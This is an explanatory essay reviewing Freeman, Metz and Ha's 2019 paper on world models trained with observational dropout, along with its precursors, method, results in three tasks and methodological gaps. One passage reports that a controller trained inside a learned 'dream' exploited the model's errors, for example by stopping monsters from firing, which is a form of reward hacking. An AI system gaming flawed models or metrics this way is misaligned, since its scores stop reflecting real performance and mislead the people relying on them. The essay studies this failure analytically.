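# "Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead" (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019): world models without forward-prediction training

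## World models before 2019 and the question the paper asked

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019), by C. Daniel Freeman, Luke Metz and David Ha, is a machine-learning paper from Google Brain that appeared at the NeurIPS conference. They built agents that received real observations only part of the time, with a second network inside each agent supplying the missing ones. They trained this network and the rest of the agent only to improve performance on the task, never to match the real observations. The network still came to behave, in part, like a predictor of what would happen next. Its predictions were imperfect, but in some cases a new agent could practise in an environment simulated by the network and then manage much of the real task.

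### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At each time step it receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera frame or the position and speed of a cart, then takes an action and receives a reward. The policy is the part of the agent that turns observations into actions, and training searches for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

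Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards. Model-based methods also learn a model of the environment, called a world model. This network takes an observation and an action and outputs what the agent might observe next. An agent can plan with it, or practise in it when real attempts are slow or expensive.

Researchers usually train a world model on a record of past experience. Each entry holds an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and the observation that followed, $o_{t+1}$. The network $M$ predicts $o_{t+1}$ from $o_t$ and $a_t$, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a forward-prediction loss, for instance the squared distance $\|M(o_t, a_t) - o_{t+1}\|^2$. This loss doesn't depend on reward, so it penalises an error about the grass beside a racetrack as much as an equally large error about the next bend.

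By 2019, training world models to predict future states was close to the default. Freeman and colleagues trace the use of neural networks as predictive models for tasks to Paul Werbos in 1987, and the use of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990. They describe model-based research as resting on an unstated assumption that a world model is a forward model, one that predicts future states. They also note that compounding errors are a standing problem with such models.

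### Ha and Schmidhuber's three-part agent

The paper builds directly on *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which divided an agent into three networks and trained them one after another. The first test was a car-racing game seen from above, with a new random track in every trial. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes, and earns reward for covering the track quickly.

1. An agent acting at random played 10,000 episodes, and the researchers recorded the frames and the actions.
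2. On these frames they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short vector from which it can roughly rebuild the image. Here the vector, $z$, had 32 numbers.
3. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next $z$ from the current $z$, the action and the network's own memory, a vector $h$ known as the hidden state. Because many environments are partly random, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next $z$ instead of a single guess.
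4. They put a small controller (their word for the policy) on top. It is linear, computing its action as $a_t = W_c[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many settings of the weights $W_c$ and $b_c$ and moved towards those that scored well.

The VAE and the recurrent network hold nearly all of the agent's weights, about 4.3 million and 422,000, while the controller has 867. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this split deliberately. Reconstruction and prediction losses suit standard gradient training, which can handle a large network. The total score of a drive is a single number, which makes it hard to work out which of a million weights deserve the credit, so they used reward to train only the small controller.

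The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials, and the full system scored 906 ± 21. The best result on the public leaderboard at the time was 838 ± 11. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed the recurrent network and gave the controller only $z$, the score dropped to 632 ± 251, and the car wobbled and missed the sharper corners. Adding a hidden layer to that reduced controller raised the score to 788 ± 141.

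These numbers don't prove that prediction improves driving, though it may. The controller received $h$ rather than a prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that $h$ must carry information about the future, since the network computes its forecast from it. But $h$ also carries information about the past, which a single compressed frame lacks. They report no score for a recurrent network trained on anything other than prediction, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of forecasting from the benefit of having a memory.

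### Training inside the dream

Their second experiment did rely on the network's predictions. It used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the agent has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2100, and an average above 750 counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the recurrent network to predict both the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die, so it could fully replace the game during training. They trained the controller entirely inside this simulated "dream" and then tested it in the actual game.

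In early runs the controller exploited the dream by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs fade as they formed, which is impossible in the actual game. Any learned model is wrong somewhere, usually in situations far from its training data, and a search for high scores will favor those situations if they raise the score. The controller also received the model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

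To fix this, they made the dream noisier by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next frame from the predicted distribution.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

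A random policy survives 210 steps on average. At temperature 0.10, the controller was almost perfect in the dream but slightly worse than random in the game, because the monsters in that dream never fired. At 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in the dream. However, the spread of ± 556 is wide, and the right temperature must be found by trial and error.

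Earlier work had run into the same problem. In the doctoral thesis *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, Togelius (2007) learned several models of how a radio-controlled toy car moves and evolved controllers inside them. One controller passed an average of 13.4 waypoints per trial in the model it evolved in, but only 0.33 with the real car. Togelius addressed this by running each controller in several differently built models and counting only its worst score. More recent papers still report the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable once the set of possible policies is large. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy trained in a learned copy of a ten-hero battle game over-extended in the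 real game because heroes in the copy survived fights that would have killed them in the real one.

A model can do well on its prediction loss and still be a bad place to train a policy, because the loss measures average error on recorded experience and the policy may reach situations with little recorded data. Ha and Schmidhuber mention, but did not pursue, an idea from Schmidhuber's 2015 paper *Learning to Think*. There, the model need not predict reliably, because the controller can learn to ignore it or to use whatever parts are useful in its own computations. That model was still trained to predict first, so a further step would be to train the model itself for usefulness.

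### A car with failing sensors

Marques, Togelius and colleagues had tried something very similar twelve years before the Google Brain paper. In *Sensorless but not Senseless* (2007), they cut off a car controller's sensors to see whether they could force it to rely on prediction. According to Togelius's thesis, they took a controller that they had already evolved to drive a simulated car around a walled track, where it averaged 2.84 laps per trial with working sensors, and left it fixed. At each time step, the sensors had a 20 per cent chance of blacking out for a random number of steps, up to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. During a blackout, the controller received readings from a second network, the predictor, which generated them from the last sensor readings (real ones, or its own previous output) and the last action.

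The group obtained predictors in three ways. They trained some on logs of earlier driving with the standard gradient method, and evolved others for accuracy, selecting the networks whose output came closest to the true readings. They evolved the rest without regard for accuracy, selecting those that got the car furthest along the track.

The predictors evolved for driving performed best by a wide margin, even though their predictions were very inaccurate. Predictors trained for accuracy helped little, regardless of the training method or whether they learned from 7 examples or 70,000. Their error on held-out data had no apparent relation to how well the car drove. Across all the controller-predictor pairs, higher prediction error was associated with better driving. In a second task, where sensor readings arrived three steps late, most of the accuracy-trained predictors did worse than no predictor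 at all.

Togelius (2007), in *Sensorless but not senseless*, a blog post about the paper, describes the successful networks as "extensions of the controller" that changed its behaviour so that it coped better with missing data, rather than predicting that data. For example, a network might make the controller turn left by reporting a wall on the right, whether or not there is one. The best evidence for this reading is a remark under the post that the evolved predictors carried over quite well to new tracks but not to other controllers. Accurate forecasts of the sensor readings should help any competent controller, so this failure suggests that the networks were fitted to one controller's habits.

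The blog post suggests that slower driving might partly explain why the evolved predictors were so successful. But Togelius, in the thesis he finished later that year, reports that the cars usually kept their speed through a blackout, and says he is not entirely sure why the predictors did so well. The networks had only one past reading and one action as input, which Togelius thought too little for an accurate forecast, so the predictors trained for accuracy had little chance of achieving it. The group also never tried a simple hand-written rule, such as letting go of the steering and the throttle whenever the sensors go dark, which Togelius concedes might have beaten every trained predictor. I don't think the experiment shows that accurate prediction is useless to a driver.

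"Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead" shows that selecting a network for how well an agent performs when data is missing can produce a network that fills the gaps and helps the agent but does not predict.

### The 2019 hypothesis

Freeman and colleagues proposed that the same kind of pressure could lead to prediction. They hypothesized that an agent can learn a useful model of the world without explicit training in forward prediction, and that "prediction may arise as an emergent property if it is useful" for the task.

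The paper's motivation comes from biology. Every natural world model that the three researchers know of, such as a brain, arose as a by-product of competition for survival. Evolution did not use a supervised loss to correct animals' predictions of what would happen next. If evolution produced prediction anyway, prediction can be a side effect of optimising for something else.

The analogy is a sound argument that this is possible, but it explains less about how an individual brain gets its model. Evolution may have produced animals that learn during their lives by comparing expectation with outcome. In that case, selection for survival built a learner that has something like a prediction loss. The 2019 agents have no such inner learning process, since training sets the weights of their world models directly. The analogy also doesn't show how often selection produces prediction and how often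 it produces the kind of trick that Marques and colleagues found.

Freeman and colleagues cite the 2007 experiment as a similar manipulation of an agent's sensors. They say their own contribution is to find out what such models learn and whether they are useful, for example for training a new policy inside them. The earlier result makes this a demanding test, because a network that only compensates for one controller's habits should be of little use to a policy trained from scratch. The 2007 group fitted its predictors to a finished controller, whereas Freeman and colleagues trained the policy and world model together.

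The paper keeps the 2018 work's division of the agent into a world model and a small policy, and the idea of training a policy inside the model and then trying it in the real environment. Its car-racing experiment also keeps the game and the VAE, which compresses each frame into a vector of 16 numbers. The VAE was trained beforehand by the 2018 procedure, on frames from random driving, using a separate image-reconstruction loss that does not depend on reward. The title's "without forward prediction" therefore refers to how the agent models change over time, not to how it compresses frames in car racing. The paper's other two tasks need no VAE.

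"Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead" drops the forward-prediction loss and the recurrent network, whose hidden state had raised the car-racing score in 2018. In the racing task, a small feed-forward network with 10 hidden units and no memory replaces the recurrent one. The world model now learns from the same total reward as the policy, which blurs the line between model-based and model-free learning. As Freeman and colleagues point out, the two networks together can be regarded as a single large policy under model-free training. They credit Sebastian Risi and Kenneth Stanley with already demonstrating this in 2019 by evolving a world model and a policy together.

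Without the prediction loss, nothing trains the world model network to predict, because the policy can act without a model as long as it receives a real observation at every step. Freeman and colleagues created a need for a model by randomly withholding real observations, a method they call observational dropout.

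## How observational dropout works

### A random model that is good enough

Before introducing their method, Freeman and colleagues give an extreme example of a useful model that can't predict. The model's parameters are set at random and never trained. The task is balance cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright on top of it.

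If the pole is light compared with the cart, almost vertical and moving slowly, two numbers describe it well enough: its angle from the vertical, $\theta$, and the speed at which that angle changes, $\dot\theta$. The simplest controller applies a force of $u_1\theta + u_2\dot\theta$, so choosing a controller means choosing $u_1$ and $u_2$. With gravity, pole length and cart mass all set to 1, the pole and controller together obey

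$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \dot\theta\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1+u_1 & u_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \dot\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is just the definition of $\dot\theta$ as the rate of change of $\theta$. In the bottom row, the 1 represents gravity, which pulls a tilted pole further over, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the controller's contribution.

The controller works if every small tilt dies away. For a two-by-two matrix, this happens exactly when the trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant (the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two) is positive. Here the trace is $u_2$ and the determinant is $-(1+u_1)$, so a working controller needs $u_2 < 0$ and $u_1 < -1$. Physically, the force that responds to tilt has to push back harder than gravity pulls, and the force that responds to speed has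 to oppose the motion.

Now suppose that an engineer doesn't know these equations and draws four numbers at random for the pole's own motion. The model with its controller might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.9\\ -0.4+u_1 & 0.5+u_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This model is physically wrong. In it, gravity pushes the tilted pole back towards upright, and the angle grows even when the pole isn't rotating. But the engineer can still look for a controller that balances the pole in this model, and $u = (-3, -2)$ does, with a trace of −1.2 and a determinant of 2.61. In the real system, the same controller gives a trace of −2 and a determinant of 2, so it balances the real pole too.

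However, a wrong model is useful only if it is "wrong in the right way", as Freeman and colleagues put it. For example, changing the 0.9 to −0.9 gives a model in which the pole leans further left as it rotates to the right. A negative trace still requires $u_2 < -0.8$, and the determinant is then positive only if $u_1$ is above 0.5. Every controller that balances this model therefore pushes the real pole over.

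The paper's appendix draws the random model's four numbers from a normal distribution and describes the search as succeeding "with high probability", but it gives no figure for the chance that a controller carries over to reality, except that it is above zero. That chance must also depend on which controller the engineer picks. In the first model above, $u = (-0.5, -1)$ also balances the pole, but it fails in reality because $u_1$ isn't below −1. The appendix's remark that almost any pair of negative entries stabilises the pole is therefore loose. It is true of the two bottom entries of the combined matrix, but not of $u_1$ and $u_2$. With Earth's gravity of 9.8 and a cart of mass 1, $u_1$ would have to be below −9.8.

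The random model also has much of the correct structure before its random parameters are chosen. It has the correct two variables, it is linear, and the controller's force enters in the correct row with the correct sign. Freeman and colleagues call the strategy "highly inductively biased", meaning that much of its success comes from the form of the model, and they warn that most real tasks don't have such a wide range of solutions. I take the example as proof that a model can be useful without predicting, but as weak evidence about any harder task.

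### One time step

In harder tasks the agent needs some real observations, and observational dropout sets how often it gets them. The method is named after dropout, a common technique for training neural networks that randomly switches off parts of the network. Observational dropout randomly withholds observations instead. In a web version of the paper, Freeman and colleagues compare the car-racing task to driving blindfolded with an occasional look at the road.

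Each time step goes as follows:

1. The policy receives an observation and chooses an action. Nothing tells it whether the observation is real or generated.
2. The real environment responds to the action, moves to its next state and pays out a reward.
3. With probability $p$, the peek probability, the policy sees the real new observation. The world model also starts afresh from this observation, which wipes out any error it has built up.
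4. Otherwise the policy sees the world model's output. The model computes it from the action and the previous observation, which may itself be real or generated.

The reward always comes from the real environment, even when the agent can't see that environment, so the agent gains nothing by imagining success, unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's controller in its dream.

Formally, the method turns one task into another. The original is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The new task has a paired state, $s' = (s_{orig}, s_{model})$. Its first entry is the true state of the environment, and its second is what the policy sees. At each step the real environment produces $s_{orig}^{t+1}$ from $s_{orig}^{t}$ and the action $a^t$, and the world model $M$ can produce $s_{model}^{t+1} = M(s_{model}^{t}, a^t)$. A random number $r$, drawn evenly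 between 0 and 1, decides between them:

$$(s')^{t+1} = \begin{cases}(s_{orig}^{t+1},\; s_{orig}^{t+1}) & \text{if } r < p\\ (s_{orig}^{t+1},\; s_{model}^{t+1}) & \text{if } r \ge p.\end{cases}$$

The preprint of "Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead" prints the inequality backwards. It gives the agent the real observation when $p < r$, which would happen with probability $1-p$ and contradicts the paper's own text. The error remains in the conference proceedings, but the poster correctly states that the agent sees the real environment with probability $p$. Some figure captions add to the confusion by calling $p$ the "observational dropout" probability, even though the agent misses 95% of the observations when $p$ = 5%.

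On average, the agent sees a real observation once every $1/p$ steps, which is every 20 steps at $p$ = 5% and every 10 at $p$ = 10%. The gaps between observations vary a lot. At $p$ = 5%, the chance that 20 frames in a row are hidden is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and the chance of 60 in a row is nearly 5%.

Between real observations, the world model takes its own previous output as input. Three steps after a real observation $s$, the policy receives $M(M(M(s, a_1), a_2), a_3)$, so any error in the first step carries into the next two. Standard training for a one-step predictor avoids this by supplying the real previous observation at every step, which is called teacher forcing. This makes learning easier, but it doesn't train the network to continue from its own errors, as it must when it later replaces the environment. Observational dropout trains the world model to do this from the start.

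### Training on reward alone

Freeman and colleagues treat the weights of both networks as one list, $w$. They say any reinforcement learning method could train these weights. They chose population-based REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams described in 1992, because it is simple and had scored well on other tasks.

Ordinary REINFORCE has an agent try random actions and then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The population-based version tries random weights instead. OpenAI, explaining a closely related method, describes it as REINFORCE in which the agent's "action" is to output an entire set of weights. For each weight $w_i$, the algorithm keeps a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and it repeats three steps, each round being one generation:

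1. It draws $N$ complete sets of weights from normal distributions with these means and spreads. Each set makes one agent, with its own policy and its own world model.
2. Each agent plays several episodes under observational dropout. Its average total reward is its score, $F_k$.
3. The algorithm moves each mean towards the values that scored above the average, $\bar F$, and adjusts the spreads on the same principle.

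In its basic form, with a step size $\alpha$, the change to the mean is

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(F_k - \bar F)\,\frac{w_i^{k}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^{2}}.$$

Suppose a weight has a mean of 0.5. One agent draws 0.7 and scores 600, and another draws 0.3 and scores 400, so the average score is 500. Before dividing by $\sigma_i^2$, the first agent contributes $100 \times 0.2 = 20$ to the sum and the second contributes $(-100) \times (-0.2) = 20$. Both contributions are positive, so the mean rises. With only two agents, the difference in scores could easily be luck, because hundreds of their other weights also differ. The method relies on many agents and generations to average out such chance differences.

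The score adds up rewards from the real environment. It includes no prediction error, because the algorithm never compares $s_{model}$ with $s_{orig}$. The world model's output affects the score only through the actions the policy takes in response to it. If $p$ were 100%, the policy would never receive that output, and the model's weights would drift at random.

The model can learn to predict because the policy has to respond well to both real and generated observations, without being told which is which. Suppose the policy has learned to push left when it sees a pole leaning left. If the real pole is leaning left during a gap, a generated observation of a pole leaning left will produce the correct push. An accurate forecast is therefore always a good output, provided that the policy handles real observations well. Other outputs are usually good too, because any generated observation that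 leads to an equally good action earns the same reward, so training doesn't penalise errors that don't affect what the policy does. The policy can also adapt to the model's distortions, which the finished controller in the 2007 experiment could not do.

Freeman and colleagues used the method on three tasks: swinging a hanging pole up and balancing it, collecting apples while avoiding fires on a grid, and car racing. The settings listed in the appendix differ widely between tasks.

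| Task | Hidden units in policy | Hidden units in world model | Agents per generation | Episodes per agent | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 10 | 30 | 384 | 16 | 10,000 |
| Grid world | 100, then 32 | 100 | 8 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Car racing | 10 | 10 | 64 | 4 | 1,000 |

A full cart-pole run takes more than 61 million episodes, compared with 256,000 for car racing and 128,000 for the grid world. That is a lot of episodes for a network with a few hundred weights, partly because training uses only one total reward per episode. A forward-prediction loss would provide a correction for every observation at every step.

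This kind of search needs no gradient through the networks, so the grid-world models can round each output to 1 (an apple in this cell) or 0 (no apple), a step that would block ordinary gradient training.

### The recurrent-network objection

Reviewer 3 raised the main conceptual objection in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). The reviewer argued that if the policy is expressive enough to tell real observations from generated ones, the world model does not need to make forward predictions. The whole agent would then be just a recurrent network, with the "world model" as its memory.

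In the cart-pole task, for example, the model might output a cart position a kilometre off the track. The policy could learn that such a value never comes from the real environment and that the other numbers encode something else, perhaps what the last real observation looked like and how long ago it was. This agent could score well even if the model's outputs never resembled a forecast.

In one sense the reviewer is right about every agent in the paper, whatever the size of its policy, because each agent carries state from step to step, as any recurrent network does. That state is $h_t$, the observation the policy receives. After the agent takes action $a_t$, $h_{t+1}$ is either the new real observation or the model's output, $M(h_t, a_t)$. The important question is whether $h$ has the same meaning when it comes from the model as when it comes from the environment.

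The design limits a private code in two ways. The state $h$ has only as many numbers as a real observation, and each real observation overwrites it, so no code survives from one gap to the next. Within a gap, though, a code that records the last real observation and the actions since then can be as informative as a correct forecast. The cart-pole is deterministic, so those facts determine exactly where the pole is now.

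Freeman and colleagues accept that a powerful policy could turn their agent into "a strange sort of recurrent network", but reply that they usually kept the policies too small for this to happen. If the world model passed on a record of the last real observation and the actions since, the policy would have to work out the pole's motion itself, which is hard with 10 hidden units. If the world model forecasts the present state instead, the policy can reuse the responses it already needs for real observations. They add that observational dropout can be viewed as a way to make a recurrent network's internal state interpretable, by forcing that state into the format of an observation and keeping the policy that reads it simple.

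I find the answer plausible for cart-pole and car racing, where the policies have roughly 70 and 200 weights. It fits the grid world badly, because the policy there has about 8,500 weights, roughly seven times as many as the smaller of the two world models that Freeman and colleagues paired it with. They cite the larger, fully connected world model as a case where the objection applies. But the same policy architecture also worked with the smaller model, which did learn to predict the result of some moves. Because the policy was the same in both cases, the difference in this task came from the design of the world model, not the size of the policy.

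The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would vary the size of the policy, hold everything else fixed and measure how well the model predicts. Its appendix mentions that a larger hidden layer and extra layers didn't meaningfully change performance on cart-pole, but a private code could also leave performance unchanged.

Similarly, the model's state isn't necessarily interpretable. Its output has the same format as an observation, but the numbers could encode something else. Freeman and colleagues did check that a cart-pole policy trained with dropout still works when it sees every real observation. This shows that the policy can use real observations, but the check doesn't involve the world model.

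A better test is to train a new policy inside the world model and then try it in the real environment, since the new policy has never learned the code. But passing would not prove that the model predicts accurately, because the random model of the balanced pole also passes. Swing-up is a more demanding case, since no linear controller can solve it and a random model is much less likely to pass.

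## What the agents and their models learned in three tasks

### Swinging up a pole

In cart-pole swing-up, the agent has to add energy until the hanging pole reaches the top, then remove energy to keep it there. The reward is highest when the cart is near the middle of the track and the pole is upright. The agent observes five numbers, most likely the cart's position and speed, the pole's angular speed, and the sine and cosine of its angle. These describe the system completely.

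Freeman and colleagues trained agents at peek probabilities (p) from 1% to 100%. An average score above about 500 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents trained at p = 10% could still solve the task, although they missed nine observations in ten. Those trained at p = 5% solved it about half the time.

These scores measure the policy and the world model together, so they don't show what the model learned. The model's outputs might be meaningful only to this policy, or the policy might have found a way of moving that works despite gaps in its observations. The transfer test evaluates the model separately.

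### A new policy trained inside the model

In the transfer test, the learned world model replaces the environment. After each action, a newly initialized policy receives the model's output as its next observation, with no real observations to correct any drift. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the researchers could presumably calculate it from the model's output. They then tested the policy on the real cart-pole. They repeated the whole procedure 10 times for each value of p, and each score is an average over 100 real episodes.

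A policy that scores above about 300 in this test swings the pole up and balances it briefly. Policies with lower scores typically spin the pole around repeatedly or drive the cart off the screen.

The most useful world models came from agents trained at p of about 3–5%. At low p, a larger share of the models produced policies that behaved sensibly on the real cart-pole, though these policies didn't fully solve the task. Freeman and colleagues conclude that at high p the agent never learns a model of the dynamics because it doesn't need one. The best-performing agents therefore didn't have the best models. An agent at p = 5% failed about half of the time, but its world model was more useful for training a new policy than the model of an agent that could see nearly everything.

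The researchers also trained two world models in the ordinary way, to predict the next observation. The training data came from a model-free agent as it learned the task from scratch.

| World model in which the new policy practised | Hidden units | Score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next observation | 120 | 274 ± 122 |
| Trained to predict the next observation | 1,200 | 430 ± 15 |
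| Best model trained on reward alone | 120 | 593 ± 24 |

The score of 593 belongs to the best solution in a population of trials. The graph of transfer scores covers 12 values of p with 10 runs each, so this solution may be the best of 120. The paper describes no similar selection among the predictive models. Selecting a solution by its score on the real task also requires access to that task, which a learned model is often meant to make unnecessary.

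Two remarks in the paper are hard to reconcile with the champion's score of 593. Freeman and colleagues write that the advantage over predictive training "goes away" when the predictive model is ten times wider, but 593 is still well above the wider model's 430. This remark makes sense if they meant their typical models. They also write that even the most successful transferred policies balance the pole only briefly before it falls, although a score above 500 is supposed to mean balancing it most of the time. A typical transferred policy is therefore a much better guide to the method than the champion.

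The size of the winning network is uncertain too. The main text gives 120 hidden units and the appendix gives 30. If the appendix is right, the network beat a predictive model four times as wide, which would make the result more impressive. But the appendix also lists only five inputs for this network, too few to include the action, so it may be unreliable about the network's size as well. The code in Google's public *brain-tokyo-workshop* repository is the place to check.

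The transfer test ran every model on its own output for whole episodes, but only the models trained with observational dropout had run on their own output during training. Even when the models were the same size, some or all of the advantage could come from this difference rather than from the absence of a prediction loss. A fairer comparison would include a predictive model trained to stay accurate over many steps of its own output, which the paper doesn't test.

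The comparison also didn't equalise the amount of training experience. The 120 runs with observational dropout, at about 61 million episodes each, would total more than 7 billion episodes. The paper doesn't give the size of the dataset used to train the predictive models.

One world model from p = 5% was wrong but still useful. Its balance point was not vertical, so a new policy trained in it learned to swing the pole up and hold it at a slant. On the real cart-pole, the same policy swung the pole up and kept it up for some time before the pole fell. In other models, even the best policy could balance the pole only briefly.

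Freeman and colleagues argue that the models make these errors because the original agent didn't need an accurate model near the top, where an occasional real observation is enough to keep the pole balanced. In their view, the swing-up is harder and depends more on the model, so training improves the model there. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They had the cart-pole's exact equations and could have compared each model's output with the true next state, region by region. The paper doesn't report this prediction error, so the evidence that these models predict comes from the transfer test and from looking at examples.

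### Apples and fires on a grid

The second task, set on a grid, allows a closer look at individual predictions. The grid is 12 × 12 cells, with walls around the edge and 30 apples and 30 fires scattered at random. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. It gains 1 point for every step and 6 for every apple, and loses 8 for every fire. It sees only a 5 × 5 window, encoded as 25 binary values for apples and 25 for fires.

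When the agent moves right, everything in the window shifts one column to the left. A perfect predictor without memory would copy this shift, drop the column that has left the window and fill the new column on the right based on how apples and fires are usually spread. It could therefore predict four of the five columns, except where the agent has eaten an apple, but would mostly have to guess the fifth. Since the models can only output 1 or 0, and any given cell probably holds neither an apple nor a fire, their best prediction for an unseen cell is that it is empty.

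The researchers compared two architectures:

- The fully connected model feeds all 50 numbers and the action into 100 hidden units, which feed all 50 outputs. It has 10,650 parameters.
- The convolutional model applies one small network to every cell. This network works out the cell's next value from its present value, its four neighbours and the action. It has 1,201 parameters.

The convolutional design nearly builds in the correct prediction rule. After a move to the right, a cell's new value is the old value of its right-hand neighbour, which is one of the small network's few inputs. Training has to find one copying rule for each action, which the model then applies to every cell. The fully connected model could represent the same shift, but training would have to find the correct source for each of the 50 outputs separately, for every action, using only the total score.

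Freeman and colleagues report that agents with the convolutional model scored reliably higher than those with the fully connected model, averaged over a hundred policies and a thousand episodes, though they say the latter did almost as well. On their scale, 0 is roughly random wandering, 2 means meeting apples two to three times as often as fires, and agents trained in a version without fires reach 3. In the reviews NeurIPS published, Reviewer 3 saw no significant difference between the two architectures and added that enough training data would eliminate the advantage of a well-suited one. Both were trained for the same single length of time, so the comparison can't show whether more training would close the gap.

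To find out what the models predicted, the researchers generated 1,000 random transitions for each action and measured how strongly each cell of the model's output correlated with the true next observation. They show the result for one convolutional model trained at p = 75%, which they describe as typical. It had reliably learned the shift only for moves down and to the right. It did not reliably predict the result of staying put, even though the correct prediction is that nothing changes. For the two moves it had learned, the correlation was high across most of the window and, as expected, low in the newly revealed row or column.

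Many of the convolutional models also failed to predict that an apple disappears after the agent eats it. This error follows from the architecture, which treats every cell alike and so can't distinguish the cell the agent is standing on.

The researchers could find no interpretable pattern in the maps that the fully connected models learned. Their agents' nearly equal scores mean that doing well at this task is poor evidence of prediction. At p = 75%, the world model supplies only one observation in four, and a run of hidden observations lasts 1.3 steps on average, which may be one reason an agent can do well with a bad model.

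Reviewer 3 judged the learned models to be "only vaguely related to ground-truth prediction". That is about right except for the two directions the convolutional model had learned well, where it is too harsh. Freeman and colleagues list "Discrete environments are hard" among the open problems on their poster.

### Driving with most of the frames hidden

Freeman and colleagues report that the car-racing agent could still do the task at p = 30%, when 70% of the frames were hidden. They say an agent that scores above about 800 gets around the track with an occasional driving error.

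At this setting, an average of 2.3 hidden frames separate one real frame from the next, and the chance of ten hidden frames in a row is about 3%. The road ahead changes little over two or three frames, so an agent might drive acceptably by acting as if the road had not changed.

The world model outputs a change to the VAE's 16 numbers for the current frame, $\Delta z = M(z, a)$, and the agent adds this change to those numbers to get its next observation. A model that always outputs zero, such as a network with all its weights at zero, therefore repeats the last frame. The researchers' design makes this crude but often accurate forecast especially easy to produce.

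The paper has no baseline that holds the last real observation until the next one arrives, which would test whether the learned changes help. This baseline would need a new policy trained from scratch on the held frames, with the same p and number of generations, so that it could adapt to the gaps equally well. If this agent also drove well at p = 30%, the 70% figure would mainly show that consecutive frames contain much the same information. If it drove worse, the difference would measure the world model's contribution. The same test would be useful at p = 10%, where an average of nine hidden frames separate the real ones and relying on an old frame should impair driving more.

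The evidence that the model does more than repeat frames comes from pictures of its output. The researchers made these with the VAE's decoder, which turns the 16 numbers back into a picture, and compared them with the frames the agent had missed. In two examples from p = 10%, the model shifted the car slightly relative to the road in response to the agent's actions, and it predicted upcoming bends. After a long gap, it also predicted a bend that wasn't there, until a real frame corrected the error.

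These pictures look like a racetrack partly because the pre-trained VAE's decoder tends to turn even a rough set of numbers into something resembling a road. Their realism is therefore not evidence that the model learned from reward what a road looks like. Their timing is better evidence of what reward training achieved, since the model learned from reward alone how the 16 numbers change after an action. But two examples can't show how often its predictions are right, and the paper gives no error rate.

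In a variant of the transfer test, Freeman and colleagues froze a trained world model and trained a new linear policy to steer, accelerate and brake using only the outputs of the model's 10 hidden units. They reasoned that if the model's predictions are useful, the features it computes them from should also be useful for driving. They repeated this five times for each value of p. Models trained at lower p were more likely to support an average score of 800, and the average score over the runs peaked at a p of about 40%. The best solution scored 873 ± 71.

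A score of 873 is remarkable for a linear policy with 10 inputs, three outputs and only about 33 weights. But it falls short of the 900 needed to solve the game, and it comes from the best of many trials, as does the cart-pole champion.

It is less clear that prediction explains the result. A linear policy on top of a frozen hidden layer is itself a small neural network with one hidden layer. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller of that general kind scored 788 ± 141 without a predictive network, though with a different VAE. The hidden units here had also already been trained on driving reward for 1,000 generations, so their features may be good for driving whether or not they are good for prediction. The paper doesn't test the same linear policy on 10 hidden units with random weights or on the hidden units of a model trained to predict frames, either of which would be a useful control.

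The paper gives two scores for comparison, 906 ± 21 from Ha and Schmidhuber and 903 ± 72 from Risi and Stanley. The caption describes both as model-based baselines that learned through a forward-prediction loss, but Risi and Stanley's agent was evolved instead. Ha and Schmidhuber did use such a loss, but their agent also had a memory. Neither score shows how a predictive model with the same 10 hidden units would have done.

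### What the models left out

Freeman and colleagues see a consistent pattern in the models' errors, none of which seriously impaired the agents. The cart-pole models were good enough for swinging the pole up but represented its balance point poorly. The grid-world models worked for some directions but not others. The car-racing model tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view, whether real or generated by the model. The researchers suggest that most tasks don't require a complete model, and that agents might learn faster if their models covered only the important parts.

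The racing error is consistent with this account, since a straight road looks much the same from a little further along. It is equally consistent with a model that has learned to do little more than repeat the last frame. Only the missing baseline could distinguish between the two explanations.

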